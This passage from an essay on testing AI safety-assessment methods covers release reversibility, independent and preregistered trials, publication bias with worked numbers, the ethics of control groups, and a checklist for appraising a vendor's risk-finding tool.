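The proposal also depends on release decisions being reversible. If a company runs a model on its own computers and a later trial shows that it is more dangerous than expected, the company can add safeguards. It can't do that for copies that people have already downloaded. The essay adds that the plan fails if the possible harm before the next trial is intolerable or the wait is too long. The plan therefore suits hosted models whose misuse seems unlikely in the next few months. For models that anyone can download, companies need adequate evidence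 before release. The essay advises companies to build safeguards in advance, because developing them can take months.

### Who runs the study and what they publish

Developers of a method know it best, but they also have a reason to want it to succeed. Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's method on OpenAI's models with private data, so outsiders can't repeat the whole study. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using public conversations instead. In Williams and colleagues' tests, forecasts based on a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Independent researchers can still use the less accurate public version to check a company's claims.

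METR's essay suggests that AI companies could pool money for trials or that government AI safety institutes could run them. Pooled funding would reduce any one company's influence. The contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find, because the companies may all prefer to withhold an unwelcome result.

Unpublished null results can make a field look much more successful than it is. Suppose researchers test 100 methods, of which only 10 help. Their trials are small, with a 20% chance of detecting a real benefit and a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding one. They should get about two correct favourable results (10 × 0.20) and two false ones (90 × 0.025). If they publish only these, readers will see about four methods that appear to work, about half of which don't, and won't know about the other 96 trials.

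The published effects will also be too large. In a trial with 12 people per group and a standard deviation of 0.15, recall must differ between the groups by about 0.13 to be statistically significant. If a method's true benefit is 0.05, any significant result in its favour will overstate the benefit by a factor of at least 2.5.

Researchers can prevent much of this by preregistering every trial and publishing the result whatever it is. Williams and colleagues did both, and also corrected a mistyped figure that had favoured their method.

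### The ethics of withholding a method

It may be unfair to withhold a new method from a control group if the method might prevent harm. Consent from the assessors doesn't resolve this objection, which is more serious here than in many medical trials because most of the people at risk are the products' users, who never agreed to take part.

The usual justification for a controlled comparison is that nobody yet knows whether the new method is better. It might use up time that engineers would otherwise spend fixing known faults, and adopting a useless method everywhere would put users at risk too. This uncertainty justifies comparing the method with usual practice, but not asking a company to stop its normal safety checks to make the comparison cleaner.

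Researchers can often avoid withholding the new method from real products by using systems with planted faults or old systems that are no longer in service. If they study products awaiting release, they can record what the control teams find with their usual method, then have the same products assessed with the new one before release. This preserves the comparison and gives users the benefit of both assessments.

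That solution doesn't work when the outcome is the number of incidents after release, because the control products must be released without the new method. Introducing the method in stages at least limits how long they go without it. Researchers should also agree beforehand to report any serious fault they find to the company immediately, and to stop the trial if one group is clearly doing better.

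### An appraisal checklist

Suppose a vendor advertises that its tool "finds 40% more risks". In the vendor's study, 12 volunteers spent an hour listing the risks of one chatbot and named an average of 10. They then spent a second hour using the tool, and their lists grew to an average of 14. The study had no comparison group that spent the second hour without the tool, and nobody checked whether the risks were real.

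| Question | This study | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers count? | Every item listed, real or not | Real hazards and false findings, judged without knowing which came from the tool |
| What was the comparison? | The same people an hour earlier | A randomly assigned group with equal time |
| How precise is the result? | If individual gains had a standard deviation of 5 items, the 95% interval is 8–72% | A sample large enough to exclude trivial gains |
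| Who took part? | Volunteers, who may have liked the idea of the tool | People who do this work for a living |
| What did they assess? | One chatbot, in one session | Several kinds of system, during ordinary work |
| Did the findings change anything? | Unknown | A record of which faults the company fixed |
| Does the result apply to current models? | Unknown | A repeat with a current model |
| Who ran the study? | The vendor, with no published plan | Independent researchers who publish a plan and all results |

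The lack of a control group and the unchecked findings could account for the whole 40% increase. Suppose 7 of the original 10 items and 8 of the final 14 were real risks. The number of real risks then rose by only 14%, and if a second hour without the tool would have produced the same rise, the tool contributed nothing.

A buyer can check the quality of the findings with little extra work, because the vendor already has the 12 pairs of lists. The buyer could ask for them and have two specialists judge the items without knowing which ones people added while using the tool. If most of the added items are real, the next step is a bigger study in which a second group gets the same two hours without the tool. That study is unnecessary if most of the added items are false.
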